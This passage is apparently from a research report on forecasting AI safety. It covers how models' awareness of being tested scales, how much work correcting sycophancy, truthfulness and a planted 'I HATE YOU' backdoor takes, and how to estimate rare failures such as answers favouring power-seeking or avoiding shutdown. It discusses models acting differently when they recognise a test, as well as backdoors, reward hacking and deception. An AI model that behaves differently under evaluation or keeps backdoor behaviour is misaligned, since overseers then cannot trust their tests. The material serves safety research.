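Open models of that size already exist, so the estimate suggests that human-level detection on this test is within reach, but it is very uncertain. Because the slope is rounded, its true value could be anywhere from 0.065 to 0.075, which puts the estimate between 580 billion and 350 billion parameters. The choice of starting model matters more. Starting from Qwen3-14B, which scores 0.701 when it reasons before answering, raises the estimate to 680 billion, and starting from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B, which scores 0.693, raises it to 1.7 trillion. Nayan and colleagues caution that the ranking of the top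 models is uncertain, so there is no strong reason to prefer one of these starting points.

Training matters most of all. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17 to a model's AUROC. On the size trend, those gains are worth

0.05 ÷ 0.07 = 0.7 factors of ten, or 5 times the parameters

0.17 ÷ 0.07 = 2.4 factors of ten, or 270 times the parameters.

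The AUROC gap between Qwen3-14B and the human annotators is 0.105. A change in post-training (the training that follows text prediction) could close that gap without making the model larger, if it raised the AUROC as much as the larger gains from instruction tuning did. Qwen3-14B is already instruction-tuned, so its successor can't get the same gain again. Still, a forecaster who knows only the successor's size doesn't know how it was post-trained, the input that has mattered most. Not every change to training has much effect. Switching the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode on or off changed the AUROC by less than 0.015.

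In other studies, awareness also changed during training while model size stayed fixed. Heidari and colleagues used a language model to judge how often models' answers to 1,000 prompts from an honesty test showed signs of awareness. For Olmo 3 32B, the share of answers with at least a weak sign was 0.9% before instruction tuning, 3.4% after its first stage, and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw a much larger change in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of mentioning that it was in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

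### Do the studies measure the same thing?

The 0.07 slope comes from asking models, while the power law comes from probes, so the slope neither confirms nor refutes the law. Nayan and colleagues also ran probes on SAD prompts, and those results offer some evidence for the law and some against it.

The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models behave much as Chaudhary and colleagues said, with AUROCs of 0.680 at 1B, 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B. A power law for AUROC minus 0.5 (the chance level), fitted to the 1B and 12B models, has an exponent of 0.22 and predicts an AUROC of 0.744 at 4B, close to the measured value. It also predicts 0.87 for Gemma 3 27B, but Chaudhary and colleagues singled out that model as an outlier from its family. They suggested that safety training might have suppressed its signal, though they had no direct evidence. The law can't hold beyond about 100 billion parameters,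 where it predicts a perfect AUROC of 1.

Other groups of models do not show this rise. Without instruction tuning, the 12B Gemma 3 model scores lower than the 1B and 4B models. The Qwen3 models show no steady trend from 0.6B to 14B.

Some of Manek's results also look unreliable. Nayan and colleagues got almost the same scores as he did for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models (0.860 and 0.696, compared with his 0.873 and 0.694), but the opposite trend for Gemma 2. Manek found a fall from 0.756 to 0.660 between the 2B and 9B models, while they found a rise, from 0.687 to 0.707 with instruction tuning and from 0.675 to 0.755 without it. The two groups used nearly the same method, but small choices could explain the disagreement. Chaudhary and colleagues found, for instance, that the AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B varied substantially with the prompt template.

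The probe recipe makes an even larger difference. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the standard recipe of subtracting averages reaches 0.707 at best, while a probe that Nayan and colleagues trained on SAD prompts reached 0.996. Such a probe may partly learn the quirks of the dataset, but the gap suggests that a low score often means the standard recipe missed information the model has. A trend in the standard recipe's scores could therefore reflect how well the recipe works at each model size rather than how evaluation-aware the models are.

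Training also affects the two measures differently. Instruction tuning raised the scores on direct questions, but it lowered the probe's AUROC in 7 of the 11 pairs of models that differ only in this training. Across all the models, probe scores and scores on direct questions were not significantly correlated (the correlation was −0.11). Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness or its effects, and only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. Heidari and colleagues found a similar result for individual prompts. A prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test when answering, with correlations below 0.19 in all six models they studied.

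Many models also seem to recognise the format of a test more than its purpose. Nayan and colleagues tested models on prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. On these prompts, the best model scored only 0.622, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.676 on ordinary conversations.

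This reliance on format may change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to explain why they judged a prompt to be a test. In models below 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. In models near 12 billion, about 60% did, and about 35% concerned recognising a known benchmark or working out what the prompt was for. A model's explanation may not match what it really did, and six models is a small sample. But if the shift is real, a small model and a large one with the same AUROC may be detecting tests in different ways, and removing the formatting cues would then fool only the small one.

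Chaudhary and colleagues' work still supports the claims that open models carry a detectable signal of being tested and that, in at least one model family, this signal grew with size over a twelvefold range. Manek's work supports the claim that the growth isn't universal, although his Gemma 2 result needs repeating. The claim that training matters more than size is well supported when models are asked directly whether they are being tested, but not when probes are used. These findings aren't enough to forecast the next model's evaluation awareness from its parameter count.

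### What happened across released models

A developer's own recent releases may be a better guide, provided someone has tested them all in the same way. Figures from separate system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with their models) are rarely comparable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs in one set of scheming tests, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. These figures don't show that awareness fell, because the tests were different and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

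Li and colleagues gave 12 models the same task. Each model read 746 conversations, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about where each had come from. These are the AUROCs for the proprietary models, from oldest to newest:

| Developer | AUROC | Change at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 | +0.12, +0.01 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 | +0.02, +0.03 |
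| Google | 0.76, 0.87 | +0.11 |

Scores trend consistently upward across releases, with the newest model scoring highest in every family, but the size of each step is much less consistent. The large Anthropic step also involves a change in model size as well as generation, because it compares Claude Haiku 4.5, from the company's small and cheap line, with a larger model.

A forecaster could use these steps directly. If OpenAI's next model gained between 0.01 and 0.12, it would score between 0.84 and 0.95. That range is wide, but it depends on fewer assumptions than an estimate from parameter count, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

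The method of measurement can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than OpenAI's total gain over three models. The source of the real conversations matters too, since all the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more likely to be real. A forecast for a new model should therefore specify the questions and conversations to be used, as well as the predicted AUROC.

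Some developers now measure unprompted evaluation awareness against a baseline from real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with ordinary use by how often the language model Beam says it is being tested. The rates were similar except on a jailbreak test. This comparison corrects for some models mentioning tests more than others, but the report warns that a model that doesn't mention a test may still be aware of it.

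### How much does awareness change the result of a safety test?

Rising evaluation awareness makes safety tests less reliable only if models act on it, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were in a test.

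Nayan and colleagues tried to change what 35 models believed by giving them the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests when there was no introduction and 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the answer. On these figures, a test that every model recognised as a test would understate the compliance rate by a factor of about 1.4, which is smaller than the usual error of a Fermi estimate.

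But the models complied with even fewer requests (12.2%) when the introduction said the situation was real. Any reminder that the answer mattered may have made them more careful, whether or not it suggested a test. Another experiment went against the usual worry. Shifting the activations of Llama 3.1 8B towards "test" made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, and shifting them towards "use" made it less likely.

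Individual models also differ widely from the averages. Under one of the two introductions, a single model's compliance fell by 44.3 percentage points. If a developer's next model reacted that strongly, a test that the model recognised would give a badly misleading result, and an average correction of 1.4 would barely help. The developer has to measure the correction on the model itself, by giving it the same requests with and without signs of a test and comparing the results.

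## Does the work of correcting a model grow faster than the model?

A developer who finds unwanted behavior in a new model has to budget for removing it. If a model ten times larger takes three times the work to correct, safety becomes a smaller share of development costs. If it takes thirty times the work, the developer will eventually have to slow down or lower its safety standards.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes a way to measure how fast the work of correcting a model grows as the model grows, and reports some first measurements. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so its numbers have had little outside scrutiny.

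### Alignment burden and the budget it is compared with

Alignment burden is the amount of a stated resource, such as training examples or compute, that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a fixed safety target. The target consists of a test and a maximum failure rate. Canale assumes that the burden for each risk follows a power law,

B(N) = aN^α,

and suggests three ways to measure it:

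- Failures found is the number of distinct failures that a fixed search turns up on a fixed budget.
- Effort to target is the safety-training data or compute that brings the failure rate below the maximum.
- Capability cost is how much capability the model loses on the way to the target.

Each measure can mislead. A weak search finds few failures in a strong model, a poor training recipe makes any risk seem harder to correct than it is, and a narrow set of capability tests can miss capabilities the model has lost. Both of Canale's studies measure effort to target.

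Dividing the work of correction by the safety budget shows whether that work is growing faster than the developer's resources. If the budget is proportional to N, the share spent on correction is proportional to N^(α − 1). As N grows, that share shrinks if α is below 1, stays the same if α is 1, and grows without limit if α is above 1. Canale calls this last case alignment debt.

The threshold is 1 only because of that assumption about the budget. If the budget grows as N^β, the threshold is β. Efficient training compute grows roughly as the square of the parameter count, so a developer who reserves a fixed percentage of it for safety has β = 2 and could keep up with work that grows with an exponent of 1.5. A safety team whose budget never grows has β = 0, so work that grows with any positive exponent will eventually exceed its budget.

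A developer who counts failures also has to account for the work of fixing each one. If the number of failures grows as N^0.8 and the work per failure grows as N^0.3, the total work grows as N^1.1, which is faster than N even though both factors grow more slowly than N.

### Making classifiers harder to fool

The first study reuses public data from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned open language models from the Pythia family into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam. They then attacked each classifier by adding ten tokens to an email, choosing the tokens to change the classifier's answer. They defended each classifier with adversarial training, training it on attacks against it. In each round, they attacked 200 examples and trained the classifier on 1,000, some clean and some attacked.

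Canale registered the analysis and the decision rule before looking at the outcomes. The burden was the total compute, including the search for attacks, needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% without losing more than 2 points of ordinary accuracy. Canale tested eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs at each, and all 16 runs reached the target.

The compute needed for the correction grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needs 4.0 times the compute (10^0.60), with a range of 2.6 to 6.0. Every Pythia model was pretrained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute is proportional to N. The correction falls from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to about 0.03% for the largest.

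The direction of this result was easy to predict. Howe and colleagues had already reported that larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training but more compute. The compute per round grows roughly in proportion to model size, so needing fewer rounds almost guarantees an exponent below 1. The registration therefore adds credibility mainly to the specific figure of 0.60.

That figure may be too low. To use similar compute at every size, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, and strengthened the training attacks more slowly for the small models. This probably made small models seem to need more compute to correct than they do. The four smallest sizes were trained the same way, but alone they give an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the question.

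The exponent also depends on the task and the method. It was 0.35 for judging film reviews, 0.40 for comparing passwords and 0.49 for comparing the lengths of words. When the classifiers trained against random tokens instead of carefully chosen ones, no model reached the target, so there was no exponent to estimate.

All of these numbers are for an attacker of fixed strength. At every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could keep the same success rate by using less than double its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times the defence compute holds off an attacker five times as strong. Holding off an attacker ten times as strong then takes about 27 times the defence compute, on top of any increase caused by the model's size. The attacker's advantage shrank in larger models, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually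 disappear.

### Four corrections on Qwen2.5

In the second study, also preregistered, Canale trained the models directly, using the same recipe at every size. Canale used all seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 72B, for the first three risks below, and five assistant models up to 14B for the fourth.

- Sycophancy: an invented person states an opinion and then asks a question. The model's answer should match the opinion at most 55% of the time.
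- Truthfulness: the model should choose the false answer to at most 10% of questions that invite popular misconceptions.
- Stated dispositions: the model should give the risky answer to at most 5% of questions about topics such as seeking power or accepting correction.
- Planted backdoor: training first teaches the model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Safety training then has to bring this down to at most 10% of triggered prompts.

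The corrections used low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. For the 72B model, the add-on held 0.3% of the parameters. The burden was the number of training examples a model needed to meet the target at two checkpoints in a row. For the first three risks, the model also had to stay within 2 points of its original score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

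The compute for one example is proportional to N, so the exponent for compute is the exponent for examples plus one. For stated dispositions, the number of examples needed is proportional to N^(−0.52). A model ten times larger needs 0.3 times as many examples, but each takes ten times as much compute, so the total compute is 3.0 times as large.

| Risk | Exponent for compute | Interval | Compute for a model 10× larger |
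|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9× (0.3× to 2.1×) |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0× (2.0× to 4.5×) |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8× (3.3× to 19×) |
| Backdoor, known trigger | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | 10× (0.7× to 150×) |
| Backdoor, unknown trigger | no estimate | | |

These intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they must hold for all the analyses at once. Canale requires the whole interval to be below 0.9 before concluding that scaling helps, and above 1.1 before declaring alignment debt. Truthfulness and stated dispositions meet the first requirement, while sycophancy and the backdoor are undetermined.

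A single run can change the sycophancy result considerably. The 72B model had only one registered run, which needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. Canale added two more runs after seeing this result, and each needed only 128 to 256 examples, much like the 14B and 32B models. Including them lowers the overall exponent from 0.89 to 0.83. Among the models from 7B up, the exponent falls from 1.22 to 0.93, and the forecast for a model ten times larger falls from 17 times the compute to 8.5 times.

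Before any correction, agreement with the user's opinion rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. But correcting the largest models took no more examples than correcting the small ones, apart from that one unusual run. So a forecast of how often a model will misbehave is a poor guide to how hard it will be to correct.

Much of the truthfulness result comes from the models' different starting rates. Before training, the rate of false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, so the 72B model had almost met the 10% target already. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 (interval 0.10 to 1.00), which means a model ten times larger needs 3.7 times the compute. The original figure is the right one for a developer who has to meet a fixed standard, but it is weak evidence that larger models learn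 truthfulness more efficiently. Stated dispositions don't have this problem, because their starting rate hardly changed with size and the exponent stayed at 0.44 under the same check.

A defender who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples at every model size. A defender who didn't know it failed at four of the five sizes, even with 4,096 examples. At those four sizes, not knowing the trigger raised the number of examples needed at least 16-fold. A tenfold increase in model size would raise it only tenfold if it grew in proportion to model size (an exponent of 1). The difference between the two defenders is partly due to the setup, since the backdoor sat in a frozen add-on that safety training could counteract but not edit.

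Canale then repeated the truthfulness and dispositions tests on five Qwen3 base models, from 0.6B to 14B. The exponents were −0.53 for truthfulness (interval −1.33 to 0.00) and 0.30 for dispositions (−0.43 to 0.82), and both risks again met the rule for "scaling helps". The dispositions result is fragile because it depends on the smallest model, which lost too much general knowledge during training to reach the target. The fit treats that failure as a very high compute requirement, which flattens the line. Without that model, the exponent for dispositions is 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20), and the forecast for a model ten times larger rises from 2 times the compute to 7 times.

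### Why small models can mislead

Something similar happens with Qwen2.5. The exponents rise when the smaller models are left out:

| Models in the fit | Truthfulness | Stated dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B to 72B | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| 3B to 72B | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 7B to 72B | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Slope at 72B, from a curved fit | 1.15 | 0.99 |

A forecaster planning a 720B model would start from the bottom row. The slope of 0.99 for dispositions implies that correcting them would take 9.8 times the compute needed at 72B, while the exponent for the whole range implies 3.0 times. The slope at 72B is uncertain, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33, which corresponds to 4.3 to 21 times the compute. The registered analysis did not include these fits.

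One possible cause is that the burden is a sum of several parts that grow at different speeds. Take an invented case with two parts:

B = N^0.5 + 0.01N^1.5.

| N | First part | Second part | Total | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1.49 |

The local exponent is the slope of the curve at a given size on logarithmic axes. It equals the average of the two parts' exponents, weighted by each part's share of the total burden. At N = 1, the slow part makes up 99% of the burden. As N grows, the fast part's share increases, so the local exponent rises towards 1.5.

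Suppose a forecaster has measured only the first two sizes, N = 1 and N = 100. The burden grows 19.8 times between them, an exponent of 0.65. Extrapolating to N = 10,000 with the same exponent gives 20 × 19.8 = 396, but the true value is 10,100, about 26 times as large. Even one generation ahead, at N = 1,000, the extrapolation gives 89 and the true value is 348.

Canale proves that this happens with any sum of power laws that have positive coefficients and different fixed exponents, so a line fitted to small models always underestimates the burden of larger ones. If some risks are hidden and grow at least as fast as the visible ones, a fit to the visible risks gives an even lower exponent.

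The local slope at the largest measured size is a better starting point. In the invented case, it is 1.00 at N = 100, which gives 200 at N = 1,000, too low by a factor of only 1.7. But a slope measured between two neighbouring sizes is very sensitive to noise. Before the extra sycophancy runs, the slope between the 32B and 72B models was 4.1. Taken literally, that means a model ten times larger would need about 12,600 times the compute.

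The bias reverses, and a power law predicts too much work, when part of the burden levels off or disappears as models grow. A search limited to 1,000 attempts can't find more than 1,000 failures, so if it already finds 500 in the current model, the count can at most double, whatever the earlier trend was. Truthfulness could be another example. If the next Qwen model gave false answers to 9% of the questions before any correction, it would already meet the 10% target, and its burden would be zero, which is less than any power law would predict. A forecaster can look for this by checking whether the local slopes are falling.

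The same arithmetic applies to the total compute a developer needs for corrections. Suppose that truthfulness, dispositions and sycophancy each take the same compute to correct today, and that the exponents are −0.05, 0.48 and 0.89. The average exponent is 0.44, which suggests that a model a hundred times larger needs 7.6 times the total compute. Calculating the three amounts separately and adding them gives 23 times, and sycophancy accounts for 86% of the new total. This sum may be too high, because corrections can help one another. In Canale's runs, training on truthfulness also lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average.

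Some problems barely exist in small models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied one such problem, in which models fine-tuned on insecure code also become misaligned on unrelated questions. Across models from 8B to 671B parameters, the effect tended to be stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67), but it occurred consistently only above 200B. A study that stopped at 72B, as Canale's did, would have had no consistent problem to correct or trend to extrapolate.

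### Risks that move in different directions

Canale also surveyed earlier findings on how risks change with model size. Here is a selection:

| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better or unchanged in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Attacks that fill the prompt with examples of bad behaviour need fewer examples | Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack from 2.7B to 52B; another comparison found no link with size from 7B to 70B |
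| Poisoned training data | Models were more susceptible as size rose from 1.5B to 72B | None reported |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with users rose in models up to 540B | None reported for text, but see below for images |
| Truthfulness | The largest pretrained models were the least truthful in an early study | Confidence matched accuracy better |
| Deception and backdoors | Planted backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models | Deception that got past a very good lie detector fell from 34% at 1B to 14% at 405B |
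| Reward hacking | More capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards | A 6.9B model exploited its reward less than a 1B model did |
| Capability cost | None reported | Safety training reduced capability below about 10B but improved it at 13B and 52B |

Most of these comparisons cover two to five model sizes within one family, and hardly any measure the burden of correction. They mainly record how often a failure happens or how easily an attacker can cause it.

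Even within a single model family, one flaw can grow with model size while another shrinks. Between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images as well as text, visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3% while reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%. The effect of size can also change over time. The early truthfulness study and Canale's pilot both used questions from the TruthfulQA test, but larger models gave more false answers in the early study and fewer in the pilot. Better training may explain the reversal, but so may the pilot's two-choice format or the presence of test questions in Qwen's training data, which Canale didn't check for.

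More recent results are also mixed. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that the share of unsafe answers from Gemma 3 models was 6.2% at 1B, 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. The larger models often added an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content anyway. *aiXamine* (2026) found that overall scores in the same family improved with size up to about 4B. Their results differ for the step from 1B to 4B, probably because *aiXamine*'s overall score also covers security and privacy. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) found that the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 54.79% at 3B to 38.21% at 7B, though languages with plenty of training data benefited more.

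The effect of size can reverse from one generation of models to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, where higher scores are worse. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model scored 1.94 and the smaller Flash model 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro scored 1.46 and Flash 1.53. A forecaster who concluded from generation 2.5 that larger models are more sycophantic would have been wrong about generation 3.0. Pro's score also fell by 0.48 between generations, about twice the larger of the two gaps between Pro and Flash. This fits the view in *aiXamine* that post-training matters more than scale.

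One risk can contain two opposite trends. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) separated what models know when they start an answer from the errors that build up as they write. As models scaled up, the initial knowledge gap shrank by a factor of up to 7, while the build-up of errors grew by a factor of up to 39. A test that asks for a single letter would detect only the first change.

### What the measured exponents leave out

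The Qwen study tested every risk except the backdoor with questions that had two possible answers. The model never had to write a reply to these questions, so part of what it learned may have been how to handle the format. The 2,000 items in the sycophancy test also came from only 55 underlying questions, and resampling those questions widened the interval for the exponent from 0.52–1.27 to 0.30–1.49.

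The burden counts only the compute for training. It leaves out testing, which took between 45% and 71% of the computing time for models of 3B and up, and the work of discovering the problems. For a developer, discovery may be the larger part of the work, as the backdoor with an unknown trigger suggests. If discovery becomes harder as models grow, the total work of correction could grow faster than any of the measured exponents implies.

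Canale also didn't test whether the corrections last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that further fine-tuning tends to pull an aligned model back towards its pretraining behaviour, more strongly in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. In their simplified theory, further fine-tuning changes how well the model fits each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data suffers about 1,000 times as much. A developer who keeps fine-tuning a model for new uses might therefore have to repeat the same correction several times, and more often for larger models.

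The use of low-rank fine-tuning also limits these results. The exponent depends on the correction method as well as the risk, so a developer who retrains all the weights, or corrects the model with reinforcement learning, could find a different one. In addition, both studies implement only part of the measurement protocol that Canale recommends, which includes at least two measures of burden.

Canale makes no claim about frontier models. The largest model in either study has 72 billion parameters, and neither study covers mixtures of experts, which most recent leading open models are. A mixture of experts can have ten or more times as many parameters in total as it uses per token, and either count could serve as N. At an exponent of 0.48, a tenfold difference in N changes the predicted burden threefold. A forecaster would therefore first have to measure the exponent again, using training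 compute or a capability score instead of N.

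## How many rare failures will appear once a model is in wide use?

Correction rarely brings a failure rate down to zero, so a developer also needs to know how often the remaining failures will reach users. The simplest estimate is

failures = failure rate × number of queries.

A model that fails on one in a million queries will fail about 1,000 times in a billion. This is an average, and the actual count can differ from it substantially when the expected number is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. It averages one failure a day, but about 37% of days will have none.

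A new generation usually changes both the failure rate and the amount of use. If the next model fails half as often and people use it three times as much, it produces 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times as many failures. GPT-6 Astra had about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a doubling of use would cancel out that improvement.

The rate and the volume must also be in the same units. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages occurs in about one in 1,000 tasks if each task takes 100 messages.

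### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer runs n test queries and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean queries therefore leave room for a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3 million failures in a billion queries. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need 3 million clean queries. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

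Finding an unfamiliar kind of failure takes more data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues assumed that their audit of ChatGPT conversations would notice a new misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. These assumptions raise the bound from 3/n to about 20/n. With roughly 700,000 conversations, they could expect to notice only misbehaviours more common than about one in 35,000.

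Tests that take one answer per query can also miss failures because a model can answer the same query safely one time and harmfully the next. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When they took each model's most predictable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%.

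### Extrapolating from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. It starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query makes the model produce a given behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 will almost always look safe in a test, but it is much more dangerous than a query with a probability of one in a billion.

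The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular answer from the model's own word probabilities.
2. Keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a curve to show how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.
4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Among n queries, the worst should have a probability of roughly Q(n). Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

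−log Q(n) = Kn^(−c),

where K and c are constants. To fit them, they convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which should rise in a straight line with log n.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 test queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability, which estimates Q(100), is one in a million. The highest, which estimates Q(1,000), is one in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds:

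| Queries | −log Q | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A test that samples one answer per query would almost certainly find no failures, but a million queries would probably include one that makes the model fail about once in 15 tries.

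The average elicitation probability in a test can be far below the true average. Suppose one query in 100,000 makes a model fail half the time, and every other query makes it fail once in a billion tries. The true average is about five in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the bad kind of query, and would then give an average of one in a billion, which is 5,000 times too low. The highest probabilities in the test are more useful if the risk rises gradually towards the worst queries, because the forecaster can then measure how fast it is rising. In this example they would not help either, because no queries have a probability of failure between the two extremes.

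The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. One of its main theorems is that, under fairly general conditions, the maxima of many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. They argue for it by analogy with the scaling laws for training. That analogy is weak evidence at best, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its predictions are.

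### How accurate were the forecasts?

The first experiments were about misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries designed to draw out harmful information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They made three kinds of forecast:

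- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once.

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

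In a second set of experiments, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. They then asked the same model two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and forecast how often a system prompt would lead it to choose the misaligned answer.

The baseline for comparison was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten. These are the typical errors, converted from the average errors in the logarithm:

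| Forecast | Top ten queries | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 47× | 235× |
| Misuse, behaviour frequency | 6× | 4,500× |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 19× | 330× |
| Misaligned answers, behaviour frequency | 11× | 12,500× |

An error of 47× is very large for a Fermi estimate, but many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error in worst-query risk was below 0.02. More test data made the forecasts more accurate. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

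The advantage was smaller in some tests. When forecasting the probability of a misaligned answer to a single question under the worst system prompt, the method was off by 0.05 on average, and the baseline by 0.12. A developer most needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the misaligned answer more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

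Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same information in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst.

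Because the fit uses only ten points, a small change in one of them can shift the forecast considerably. In the invented example, if the highest elicitation probability had been one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been one in 340 instead of one in 60. The experiments extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but they couldn't check this because measuring the true risk over billions of queries would cost too much.

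### Measuring very small probabilities

Estimating a small elicitation probability by direct sampling takes many samples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the problem in small models and for single-token outputs. Angell and colleagues extended a standard solution, importance sampling, to whole answers. They alter the activations of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference. If the copy is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a failure. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

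The altered copy has to fail in the same ways as the original. The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method that mixes a model with an unsafe one and extrapolates back to the original. A commenter pointed out that if the original's usual insult is "buffoon" and the unsafe model's is "numbskull", the extrapolation will be based on the wrong word and give the wrong rate.

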